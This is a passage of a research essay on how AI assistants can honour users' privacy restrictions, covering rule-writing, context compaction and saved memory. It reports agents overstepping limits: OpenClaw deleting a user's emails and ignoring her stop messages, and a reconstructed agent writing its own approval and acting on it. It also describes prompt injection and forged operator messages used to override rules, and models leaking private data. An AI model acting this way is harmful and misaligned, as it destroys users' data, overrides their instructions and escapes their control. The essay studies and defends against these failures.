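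How a rule is divided into fields also matters. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) divides each rule into decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, so a recipient or an expiry date would have to go under "condition". *AudAgent* (2025), which describes a tool for auditing agents against companies' privacy policies, has fields for the type of data, its collection, purpose and disclosure, and how long the company keeps it. Strong models usually agreed on how to fill in these fields when a policy was well structured, but could disagree when its wording was ambiguous.

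### Three ways to write it

The user could choose a label from a menu, such as "me and my doctor", while pasting in the document, so no software would have to interpret a sentence. But the user has to stop and choose, and no menu can cover every wish. People also make mistakes with permissions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 205 people deciding what a personal assistant could share and found that they often allowed too much or too little.

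A model could instead write the rule without help. Conseca, a system that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) built at Google and describe in *Contextual Agent Security*, does this for each task. Its policy model reads the user's request and other trusted information, such as email addresses, but not the contents of emails, where an attacker could hide instructions. It then writes a constraint for each tool, with a reason in plain English, and ordinary code enforces the constraints. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed replies only to work addresses and only if the subject line contained "urgent". This rule is easy to check but isn't quite what the user asked for, since an urgent email may not have that word in its subject line.

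Agents using Conseca completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks, compared with 14 with no policy and 0 with a fixed policy that blocked every change. The tests were small and used an old model, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call for data from real use.

The third option is for a model to propose a rule and the user to confirm it. Conseca's reasons make this possible, and its developers suggest it. It seems the best fit for a chat, because the model does the drafting and the user, who alone knows what the request meant, makes the final decision. Whether it works depends on what errors models make and whether users would notice them.

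### Errors in rules that models write

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy identify several errors that leave a rule looking correct, including the first three examples below. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found others, including the last two examples, when they used a model to turn customer-service policies into rules for agents' tool calls.

| Error | Example | The same error in the thyroid rule |
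|---|---|---|
| The prohibition disappears | The code refuses by default but contains no active ban | A general permission to email the manager lets the result through |
| A condition disappears | The code omits "for their team" | "Only for the letter" becomes "for anything sent to the doctor" |
| One person becomes a group | "The assigned nurse" becomes every nurse | "My doctor" becomes any doctor, including the company's |
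| The meaning reverses | An agent may not request payment while a bill is overdue, the only time it should | The rule blocks the doctor's letter |
| The rule blocks its own condition | Customers must log in first, but the rule also blocks the login tools | The assistant needs consent before any message, including the one that asks for consent |

Such errors are common. Yu and colleagues extracted candidate rules from an airline's policy and a retailer's. Before repairs, 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retailer rules had structural defects that would have stopped them from working properly. Simple checks against the list of tools caught these defects without another model. The reversed payment rule passed the checks because it was well formed. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying old conversations, in which it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

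Measured accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a correct rule. *Reparo* (2026) reports that 99–100% of its generated policies were valid after a validator guided repairs, but a valid policy can still grant access to the wrong person. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted a rule as correct only if it compiled, met style checks, and allowed and refused the right test requests. A single prompt to Claude produced a correct rule for 15.3% of 372 plain-English statements, while their step-by-step process produced one for 50.3%. In most of its failures, the single prompt produced no rule at all. On the 77 statements for which both methods produced a rule, the single prompt was correct for 74.0% and the step-by-step process for 90.9%. The tests could still miss a misunderstanding, because the process generated them from its own interpretation of the statement.

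*AutoCedar* (2026) used a stricter standard, equivalence to a reference policy. Its system met that standard in 89.0% of 200 cases, against 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. On requests drawn from healthcare, education and conference-management requirements, the system could express 85.4% and decided 99.3% of those correctly, or about 85% of all the requests, against about 35% for direct generation. These results are encouraging, but people write requirements documents to be precise, and the user's sentence about the blood test is much looser.

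Rules for agents' tasks are closer to what a chat would need, because a model has to derive them from what a user typed. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a list of permitted tool calls for each request and updates it as the agent learns more. This reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo test from 39.9% to 1.0%, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) compared rules written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 with drafts that people had revised over several rounds. Attackers who adapted their methods got past the models' own rules in about 10% of banking scenarios but never got past the revised ones. A model took 5 to 9 seconds to write each set of rules, at an average cost of about two cents, so writing one for every restriction could be affordable in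 a product.

Vague requests caused many of the remaining failures. When Yu and colleagues reran Progent on banking tasks with a smaller model, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, and most of those involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". The request didn't specify the payee, so the rule didn't either, and the attacker's account number passed the check. A rule that refers to "my doctor" has the same gap until someone links the phrase to an address. Yu and colleagues' own rule closed the gap by allowing payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill from a new payee.

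These tests measure whether a rule keeps an attacker out, but not whether it matches what a user wanted to keep private. Researchers, rather than ordinary users, corrected the rules. *Soteria* (2026) reports that turning each set of policy documents into rules took a few hours, and its audit still found wrong and missing rules. An ordinary user won't spend hours writing rules to protect a blood test result. Many people would probably also approve a faulty rule, just as most of Claude Code's testers approved a dangerous command.

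A confirmation would probably work better if it showed the rule's consequences instead of its code. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) proposes readable summaries of the requests that a policy allows or denies, because errors can be small. In one example, a model asked to give developers access to project files might write "project-\*" where "project-data/\*" was correct. For the thyroid rule, the product could ask about a borderline case: "Should this also keep the result from friends at your company?" The answer would give more information about what the user wants than a click on "Approve".

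### When someone else's instructions conflict

A correct rule may still conflict with what the operator wants. For example, a user's employer may provide the assistant and instruct it to record the reason for every absence. If the user asks the assistant to keep their reason secret from the employer, it can't follow both instructions.

Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, the operator's instruction normally takes priority. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, operators can also limit what Claude does for users, but Claude should refuse to take part in illegal action against users, including privacy violations. That protection doesn't settle the dispute if the employer may lawfully ask why someone was absent.

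Software that enforces several people's policies needs an exact order of precedence. Shi and colleagues let an organisation, an agent's developers and its users each add lasting policies, ranked by authority. The software checks the highest-ranked policy first and moves to the next only if that one neither allows nor forbids the tool call. If the employer's higher-ranked policy explicitly allows the assistant to send reasons for absence to the personnel department, the software never checks the user's rule against sending them.

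It seems better to let any party forbid a disclosure, and to let no party override another's prohibition, because someone can send a delayed message later but can't take back a disclosure. Some employers won't accept this in their own software. The assistant should then tell the user, before they rely on the restriction, that it can't keep the result from the employer. Software could find such conflicts early if the operator's instructions were also written as rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a way to translate system prompts, tool definitions and policy documents into Cedar.

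Other people's interests can also limit a restriction. A user is entitled to keep the blood test out of a leave email. But if a fitness-for-work form includes a question about thyroid disease because the job involves driving a bus, the assistant shouldn't enter a false "no" to honor the restriction. It can leave the answer blank and explain why.

### Who can lift a restriction

Normally, the person who made a restriction should be the one to lift it. In Pearson and Casassa Mont's EnCoRe project, users withdrew or changed consent in the same web interface where they had given it. A chat product could similarly list the user's active restrictions, each with a button to remove it. It would then less often have to infer whether a request such as "Explain to my manager why I need the morning off" cancels a restriction.

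When users do change a rule in conversation, tightening it is safer than loosening it. Shi and colleagues apply this distinction automatically. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the old policy P allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows, the software accepts the change at once if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change that only adds restrictions takes effect immediately, while any other change needs the user's approval. For example, "Don't tell my sister either" would apply immediately, but "My manager can know now" would prompt a confirmation. A logic solver compares the old and new policies, so a persuasive email can't influence the comparison. Only 6% of policy updates in tests needed approval, so users would see few prompts. Cardei and colleagues instead fix the policy at the start of a task and leave changes in the user's wishes to future work.

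The software also has to verify that the permission came from the user. Yu and colleagues' system accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. If an injected instruction leads the agent to output "the user has approved this transfer", that statement doesn't authorize the transfer. Each confirmation also covers only one attempt, so a retry needs a new one. Permission to tell the manager about the thyroid result once wouldn't cover next month's email.

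But a user's message may contain someone else's words. The user might paste an email from the manager that ends, "We've agreed you'll include the medical reason." The product should treat pasted text as data, even when it arrives in the user's turn. A relative at an unlocked laptop is harder to detect, because the account is genuine and the words are freshly typed. In Pearson and Casassa Mont's approach, users sign their policies with a private key, which at least ties a policy to whoever holds the key. A chat product could ask for a password or fingerprint before loosening a health restriction, which would be tolerable if it were rare.

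### A test on real conversations

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a plain-language request and the rule made from it should lead to the same decision in every situation the system could reach. No one can check this directly because the request is ambiguous, so the best available substitute is to ask the person who wrote it.

Existing benchmarks mostly avoid translating plain-language requests into rules. *POLAR-Bench* (2026) starts with structured rules and has a model turn them into a user's privacy preference of about 40 to 100 words, with every restriction included. Such text doesn't test a translator on the main difficulty, which is that real users leave things out.

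The closest existing evidence is about phone permissions. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people to describe their privacy preferences in their own words and collected 14,682 of their decisions about whether apps could use things like their location or contacts. GPT-4o agreed with 66.5% of the decisions without the descriptions and 70.4% with them. A description raised agreement by 55 percentage points for one person and lowered it by 33 for another. The models are now old, and they applied the descriptions directly instead of writing rules. Still, a general description of someone's preferences is evidently little help in many particular cases. Past decisions may be more useful. Wu and colleagues predicted data-sharing choices with 66.9% accuracy when they had no history of a user's permissions, and decisions from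 one to four earlier queries improved this by 10.8%.

A better test would collect restrictions that people had typed in real conversations, with their consent, and turn each into three rules, one made by menu, one by a model alone, and one by a model with the user's confirmation. The researchers would then show each person possible later outputs, such as a leave email that mentions a clinic or a message to a sister, and ask which ones the restriction should block. They should also test a model that rereads the original sentence each time on the same cases, since supporters of training propose that approach.

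The results should report separately how often the rule allows an output the user would block and how often it blocks one the user would allow. A single agreement score could mislead. For example, if the user would allow 95% of the outputs, a rule that allowed everything would score 95%.

The researchers would also need to check users' answers. When Groschupp and colleagues showed people a model's decision that differed from their own, along with the model's reasons, people accepted the model's decision 49% of the time. They were much more willing to accept a stricter decision than a looser one. Of those who had allowed access, 60% accepted a refusal, but only 27% of those who had refused access accepted a decision to allow it. The researchers should therefore ask each person about the same outputs again a few weeks later. If users agree with their own earlier answers only 90% of the time,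 we can't expect any translator to match their answers much more often.

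## Does the restriction survive a long conversation?

A rule kept in separate software stays equally strict throughout a conversation, but a restriction that exists only as a sentence in the conversation can stop working before the user asks for the leave email. It can fade, meaning that the model follows it less reliably as text accumulates, even though it is still in the context window. Compaction can also remove it, if the summary that replaces the early turns leaves it out. Better training could reduce fading, but once the restriction has been removed, other software has to supply a copy.

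### Fading

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following rules during a debugging session with no attacker. At turn 2, the model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report, in which the model could break any of the rules. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials. The table gives the share of reports that followed each rule for Mistral Large 3, which showed the clearest decline.

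| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Compliance fell far for only two of the five prohibitions, and results for individual rules exist for only four of the models, so Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist is too broad. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell similarly, from 60% to 10%, but it also left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule in 178 trials of the same kind, so fading isn't inevitable.

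Gamage's explanation is that a model gives less weight to a passage as more text follows it. The kind of text may also matter, since in the two models that had a suitable control, adding descriptions of cloud-computing tools caused more violations than adding neutral descriptions of similar length. Gamage also considers a rival explanation, that each reply containing the incident number makes the model more likely to include it again, whereas a reply without bullet points provides no such cue. A reply that breaks the rule also gives the model an example to copy.

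These explanations lead to different predictions for the thyroid result. The restriction is a prohibition, so following it leaves no visible trace in the conversation. But a recipe and a spreadsheet give the model no occasion to mention the result, so there are also no bad examples to copy. Gamage used formatting rules because software can check them exactly, and left rules about disclosure for a later experiment. The figures show that fading can happen, but not how often it happens with private data.

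Instructions to include something can fade too. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, tested a model over ten requests, the first of which told it to work a certain concept into its replies. The score for the concept fell to 0.64 and then to 0.20 by turn 10, when a model with no such instruction scored 0.16. The effect of the paper's own training method also weakened over the ten turns at first, because its training examples were single exchanges. After the researchers put unrelated earlier conversation in front of half the examples, the method's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 before the change. Fading therefore seems to result at least partly from how a model is trained.

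The user's own later messages can add to the problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that models lost up to about 30% of their single-turn accuracy when the user's aims changed during a conversation, although those tasks involved no restrictions. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a benchmark closer to the leave email example, which tests whether a model will drop a constraint to accommodate a user who applies ordinary social pressure rather than a jailbreak.

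Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence on longer conversations in *Lost in Context Compaction*, although the paper is mainly about the removal of constraints. They put a constraint, such as a ban on using the user's name, in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. They then asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to choose between a reply that followed the constraint and one that broke it. The model chose correctly 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 46% to 51% when the history contained no constraint. When the constraint came after a short summary, just before the question, the model chose correctly 94% to 98% of the time on average.

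The pattern was similar when gpt-oss-120b wrote its own replies and tool calls. On a smaller set of constraints, it complied 73% of the time when the constraint was at the start of the history, 28% when there was no constraint, and almost always when the constraint came after a summary. So the model could follow these constraints, but having so much text between the constraint and the response lowered its compliance. It is a 2025 model and was working near the limit of its context window, and newer models may do better.

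### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added, "don't action until I tell you to." In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this workflow had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction and then began deleting emails. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but they didn't work, so Yue ran to the computer to shut it down.

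Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that the agent afterwards added the instruction to a memory file, which compaction does not change. Yue called the episode a rookie mistake. The mistake is easy to make, because the test on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem.

Compaction doesn't explain why the deletions continued after Yue told the agent to stop. Her messages were new, so no summary had removed them. If the deletion software had required Yue's confirmation, it would have blocked the deletions whether the agent had lost the instruction or was ignoring it.

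### What summaries leave out

Wang and colleagues reconstructed the incident with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. They gave the agent almost the same instruction and compacted its context once, at 100,000 tokens, with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The simulated user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

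Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction solved only part of the problem, as the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 separate summaries.

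The researchers then measured removal more widely by inserting 15 constraints into 50 long histories each of tool use, research and chat. The summaries averaged about 1/182 of the original length. A judge model checked whether each summary still contained the constraint, and its verdicts matched a human's in all 50 cases compared. On average, only 17% of constraints survived.

That average combines very different methods, two of which used no summarising model and kept almost nothing. The table gives the survival rates for two models, each with two prompts, and for a separate extractor the researchers built.

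| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Separate extractor | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

OpenClaw's prompt explicitly asks for the user's constraints and preferences. This greatly helped GPT-5.4-mini in two settings but had no effect on either model in chat. The chat histories were an unusually hard test because each combined more than 100 separate conversations. But people do use one chat for unrelated things, and a restriction on blood test results is easy to overlook in a summary that also covers recipes and spreadsheets.

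Three of the 15 constraints concerned information. They barred the model from using the user's name, writing down the user's phone number, or opening files in a confidential folder. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 53% of these constraints in the tool-use histories and none in chat. The extractor kept 92.4% across all three settings. These constraints are the closest to the thyroid restriction, although none allows sharing information with one recipient but not another.

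Users can improve the odds a little that a restriction survives compaction. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints stated in the first message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message before compaction. Calling a constraint important also helped, as did repeating it, though each repetition helped less. None of this helps much if the user has forgotten the restriction, which is when they most need the model to follow it.

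More capable models also drop rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave long programming tasks to models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One set of tasks had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first compaction summary left out about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. For the two models with the largest context windows, earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores, so a developer who watched only those scores would not notice a problem.

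Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files after compaction, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost. In real sessions between programmers and coding agents, they found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

The same imbalance could affect the blood test. If the user uploaded it as a file, an agent could lose the restriction in compaction and then reopen the file to find a reason for the leave request. If the user pasted the result into a chat, a very short summary might at least leave out both the result and the restriction.

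### Rules that models already hold

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured what agents do once a rule is gone from their context. Each test began with a rule, continued with enough harmless work to fill the context window, and ended with a request for something the rule forbade. Software, rather than a judge, checked the resulting tool call. Across seven models and 1,323 episodes, the agents never broke the rules when the full conversation was present. After one compaction, they broke them 30% of the time. Agents that were never given a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction undid well over half of the rules' effect.

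Results ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The agent never broke a rule when a judge found that the summary still contained it, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. When summaries were swapped between models, which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model read it. On the tasks in this comparison, GLM-5.1 broke 7% of rules after reading its own summary and 53% after reading DeepSeek's. A company that uses a cheaper model to write summaries could therefore weaken the restrictions on a better one.

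The rule's position also mattered. In tests with three models, violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, because the software left that message out of compaction and the agent always received it intact. A user's restriction is thus in the least protected place, but only because of how developers built the software, and they could leave it out of compaction too.

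Chen also compared two kinds of rule. Five were arbitrary policies that an organisation might set, such as a ban on purchases above $100. Four were norms that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the arbitrary policies and by 6 points for the norms. Violations of the ban on emailing anyone outside the company, the policy closest to the leave email, rose by 62 points. Disclosure of the social security number didn't rise.

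Training works best as a backup for restrictions that match what the model would have done anyway. Compaction removes text but doesn't change the weights, so what a model has learned in training survives. If a model has learned not to share an employee's blood test with a manager, it will probably leave the result out of an email to the manager even after losing the restriction. But developers can't train in advance for a wish that only one user has expressed. Telling a sister about a thyroid problem is normally fine, so a model that has lost the words "only for the letter to my doctor" has no reason to keep it from her.

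Developers could also train models to write better summaries. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already includes summarising in its model's reinforcement learning. The same kind of training could reward a summary for keeping the user's restrictions as well as for helping to finish the task.

### Keeping a copy outside the conversation

A simpler remedy is to store restrictions outside the text that gets compacted. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that does this with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and no extra training.

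1. After each user message, the small model checks for an instruction that should continue to apply. It also receives the assistant's previous reply, to help it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward".
2. It writes any such instruction as a single sentence and adds it to a list, unless the list already has it.
3. After each compaction, the software appends the list to the summary.

With the list, the model complied with 93% to 96% of constraints, compared with about 54% when it had only the summary. Reading all the user's messages in a history of 100,000 tokens took at most about 13 seconds. Adding an instruction to the summarising prompt to keep every constraint worked less well. In chat, it raised the share of constraints that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

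The extractor might still miss the thyroid restriction. It is prompted to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task and to discard uncertain cases. "Use this only for the letter to my doctor" looks a lot like an instruction about the current task, although its main purpose is to limit all later uses of the data. For private data, it would be safer to keep uncertain cases and ask the user about them.

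In a similar method, which Chen calls pinning, the software stores the exact text of a rule, reinserts it after every compaction and checks that it is still there. Pinning used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was somewhere in the full conversation.

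This result looks better than the 13 sessions in which an agent deleted emails despite a restated instruction, but the tests differed. Chen's agents received the forbidden request soon after compaction and made a single tool call. The inbox agent received its reminder once and could then continue for hundreds of turns on a task that kept giving it reasons to delete emails. Pinning keeps a rule from being removed, but the rule's influence on the model can presumably weaken until the software inserts it again. Gamage recommends repeating important rules every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3.

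Even with pinning, violations rose to 17% when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules. Labelling the rules as impossible to override lowered this only to 10%. A model can't reliably tell a genuine change from a forged one if both arrive as text, so changes need a separate channel, such as a settings page. Anyone who can put text into an agent's context may also be able to make compaction drop a rule, so a product shouldn't rely on the summary to preserve it. Pinning also requires a rule that software can quote, which excludes anything the user only implied.

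### The right words about the wrong data

Compaction can also damage a restriction without removing it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes three failures. Eviction removes the rule. Weakening makes it more permissive, as when "delete only if the verification succeeds" becomes "clean up when appropriate". Misbinding keeps the rule but applies it to the wrong person, action or object. The table shows how each could affect the thyroid restriction.

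| Failure | What the summary might contain | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Nothing about the restriction | The leave email gives the diagnosis |
| Weakening | "The user prefers discretion about health" | The email mentions the endocrinology clinic |
| Misbinding | "The letter is only for the doctor" | The model protects the letter but uses the blood test freely |

Misbinding matters most for restrictions on specific data. A rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" applies to every email, so the model has no particular item to mistake for another. But the user's restriction identifies the blood test only by the word "this". Once compaction has removed the document, "this" refers to nothing, or to whatever the model takes it to mean. If the user later uploads a cholesterol test, the model might apply the restriction to that instead.

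Pinning the user's exact words wouldn't help, because the word "this" would remain without what it referred to. A test that only checks whether the restriction is still in the summary could also pass a restriction that is no longer attached to the right data. Santos-Grueiro recommends attaching rules to stable identifiers rather than to pronouns or positions in the text. For the blood test, the software would have to save something like "blood test uploaded on 3 March, document 17" when the user makes the restriction, which is close to giving the document a label.

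This argument is based on how such restrictions work, not on observed failures. Of the three failures, misbinding had the weakest support in Santos-Grueiro's experiments. But most of the other studies used general rules, which are the least likely to reveal misbinding.

### How often conversations get that far

Most of these experiments deliberately filled the context window or forced compaction. Santos-Grueiro checked how full it was in recorded runs of two existing agent systems, one doing customer-service tasks and the other programming. The measure was

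ρ = (text competing for space) ÷ (space available for it),

so text overflows when ρ exceeds 1. Across 1,996 points in the recordings, the highest value was 0.044 for customer service and 0.113 for programming. Nothing came close to overflowing, so compaction had no reason to remove a rule.

When Santos-Grueiro replayed the recordings with much less space, rules in protected positions always survived, but most ways of shortening ordinary history lost the rules stored there. One programming setup kept every rule in ordinary history up to ρ = 0.75 and none from ρ = 1. Rules can therefore be lost once space runs out, but these agents never reached that point in their normal work.

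Losing a rule also doesn't always lead to a forbidden action. In another test, five models had access to a forbidden tool in a total of 90 runs and never proposed using it. This is limited evidence because the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the runs, and the tool descriptions hinted at the policy in all 90. Even if models broke a missing rule 10% of the time, 20 independent runs would produce no violations about 12% of the time. In a separate comparison on document disclosure, models revealed a secret in 4 of 24 runs without the rule and in none of 24 with it.

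The conflicting results mostly concern different situations. An ordinary forty-turn chat doesn't fill the context window, so fading is the main danger to the restriction on the leave email. An agent that reads hundreds of emails or works on a program for hours may compact its context many times, so removal is a serious danger. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

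A simple calculation shows which number is missing. Let c be the share of conversations in which compaction occurs between the restriction and a later output that could break it. Let s be the share of summaries that keep the restriction intact, and let v₁ and v₀ be the rates of violation without and with it. Then compaction adds violations in

c × (1 − s) × (v₁ − v₀)

of conversations. Taking 17% for s from Wang and colleagues, and 38% and 0% for v₁ and v₀ from Chen, the result is about 32% if every conversation is compacted and 0.3% if one in a hundred is. The inputs come from different tests, so these are only illustrations, but the answer depends heavily on c, and no one has published c for restrictions on users' data.

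Only companies that run chat products and agents can measure on a large scale how often restrictions survive long conversations. With users' consent, they could find conversations that contain a restriction on specific data and record whether the conversation was compacted into a summary before the data next became relevant. Reviewers would then check whether each summary included the restriction, stated it at full strength and applied it to the right data.

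To measure the effect on outputs, the company could replay the next relevant request four times without sending anything: with the full history, with the full history and the restriction repeated at the end, with the summary alone, and with the summary and the restriction. Comparing the two full-history versions would show how much the restriction's effect fades, and comparing the two summary versions would show how much harm a missing restriction does. The users should judge which outputs broke their restrictions. The company should report results for chats and agents separately because a combined average wouldn't accurately describe either.

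## Does the restriction hold after the conversation ends?

After the user sends the leave email and closes the chat, the blood test may still appear in the product's saved notes, in what the assistant tells other people, in the provider's logs, and in a later model's training data. Separate pieces of software make these copies, and none is required to check for a restriction, unlike the recipients of data with a sticky policy.

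### What a product saves as memory

A memory is usually a short statement about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. ChatGPT can extract memories after each turn, and Claude can extract them at the end of a session. When the user starts a new conversation, the software puts all the saved memories into the system prompt, so the model reads about the thyroid problem before the user asks for anything. Some products also search old chats and add passages that resemble the new request.

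Whether the restriction survives depends on how the extracting model writes the statement. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reproduces a prompt modelled on Mem0, a widely used memory tool. It tells the model to save lasting facts, preferences and standing rules, each as "one concise English declarative sentence", with no record of where it came from. The user's message about the blood test could turn into any of these:

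| Saved memory | Effect on an email next month |
|---|---|
| "The user has an overactive thyroid." | The model has the fact and no sign of a limit |
| The same sentence, with the restriction saved as a separate entry | The limit works only if the software supplies both entries |
| "The user has an overactive thyroid; mention it only in the letter to their doctor." | The limit arrives with the fact, as text the model may or may not follow |

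The last version is closest to a sticky policy, but a prompt that asks for concise, separate facts makes the other two more likely. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) studies a similar loss, in which extraction records a hedged remark as fact. Its remedy is an instruction to keep words such as "probably" or "a user mentioned". Developers could add a similar instruction to keep conditions, though the paper did not test this. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a memory system that must not merge facts that hold under different conditions, and must never share a protected entry with other users. The system is still allowed to give the entry to all of the same user's agents, including one that writes to the manager.

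*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), the newest study of real products, tested what chatbots still had stored after a user deleted the chat history. In June and July 2026, the researchers opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, and chatted as two invented people with 83 personal attributes each. The chats mentioned the attributes while asking for ordinary help and never asked the product to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but left saved memory on. ChatGPT still had 80.7% of the attributes, including 91% of those about health. Copilot had 39.8%, Gemini 33.7% and Claude 31.3%.

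When the invented users in a second set of chats asked for help with pasted text that contained a phrase such as "remember", storage rose to 65.1% for Copilot and 47.0% for Claude. A hospital letter that says "Remember to bring this result to your appointment" could plausibly have the same effect, even though the instruction is meant for the patient.

Users can't reliably check what a product has saved. ChatGPT, Claude and Replika displayed some memories after the ordinary chats, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the attributes. Direct questions such as "Do you remember my blood type?" revealed about 21 percentage points more of the attributes, on average, than the memory pages did. The difference was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. A user who found nothing about a thyroid on the memory page could wrongly conclude that the product had followed the restriction.

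None of the invented users stated a restriction, so the audit doesn't measure how often a product saves something after a user has limited its use. It does show that products normally store health data without being asked. A restriction such as "only for the letter to my doctor" gives a product a good reason to save nothing, because the permitted use ends when the letter is finished.

### Saved facts in the wrong message

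*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do with a large store of personal facts. It used ten synthetic people with an average of 147 attributes each, such as a medicine dose or a withheld bonus. Each person had about 46 tasks, which paired a goal with a recipient, such as applying for a loan from a bank officer. For each task, the model received all the person's memories and wrote the message to the recipient.

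The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each attribute belonged in the message from the viewpoints of a privacy fundamentalist, a pragmatist and an unconcerned person. They scored only the attributes on which all three agreed. In a typical task, about 7 attributes were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. A second model then counted an attribute in the finished message only if the message stated its full value. The figures therefore leave out hints, so "an appointment at the endocrinology clinic" would not have counted as disclosing the thyroid result.

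The violation score is the share of attributes that the model disclosed at least once in a task where they didn't belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that the model included. Each model wrote every message five times.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
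| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5's scores are the share of attributes it had improperly disclosed, not the share of its messages that contained a leak. That share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when GPT-5 wrote each message five times. If every attribute had been equally likely to leak each time, five attempts would have raised 9.6% to about 40%. The lower actual figure suggests that some attributes leaked repeatedly, while others appeared only in an occasional draft. A user who tests an assistant once and sees no leak therefore learns little about whether it will leak in the next forty emails.

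Models often chose the right subject but disclosed too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it supplied 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also disclosed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones at least once. This mistake is easy to make in the leave email, because the absence is for a medical reason and the thyroid result is a medical fact. Other leaks were about unrelated subjects. In one message, a model told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence, and in another, a model gave a human resources office the case number of a divorce.

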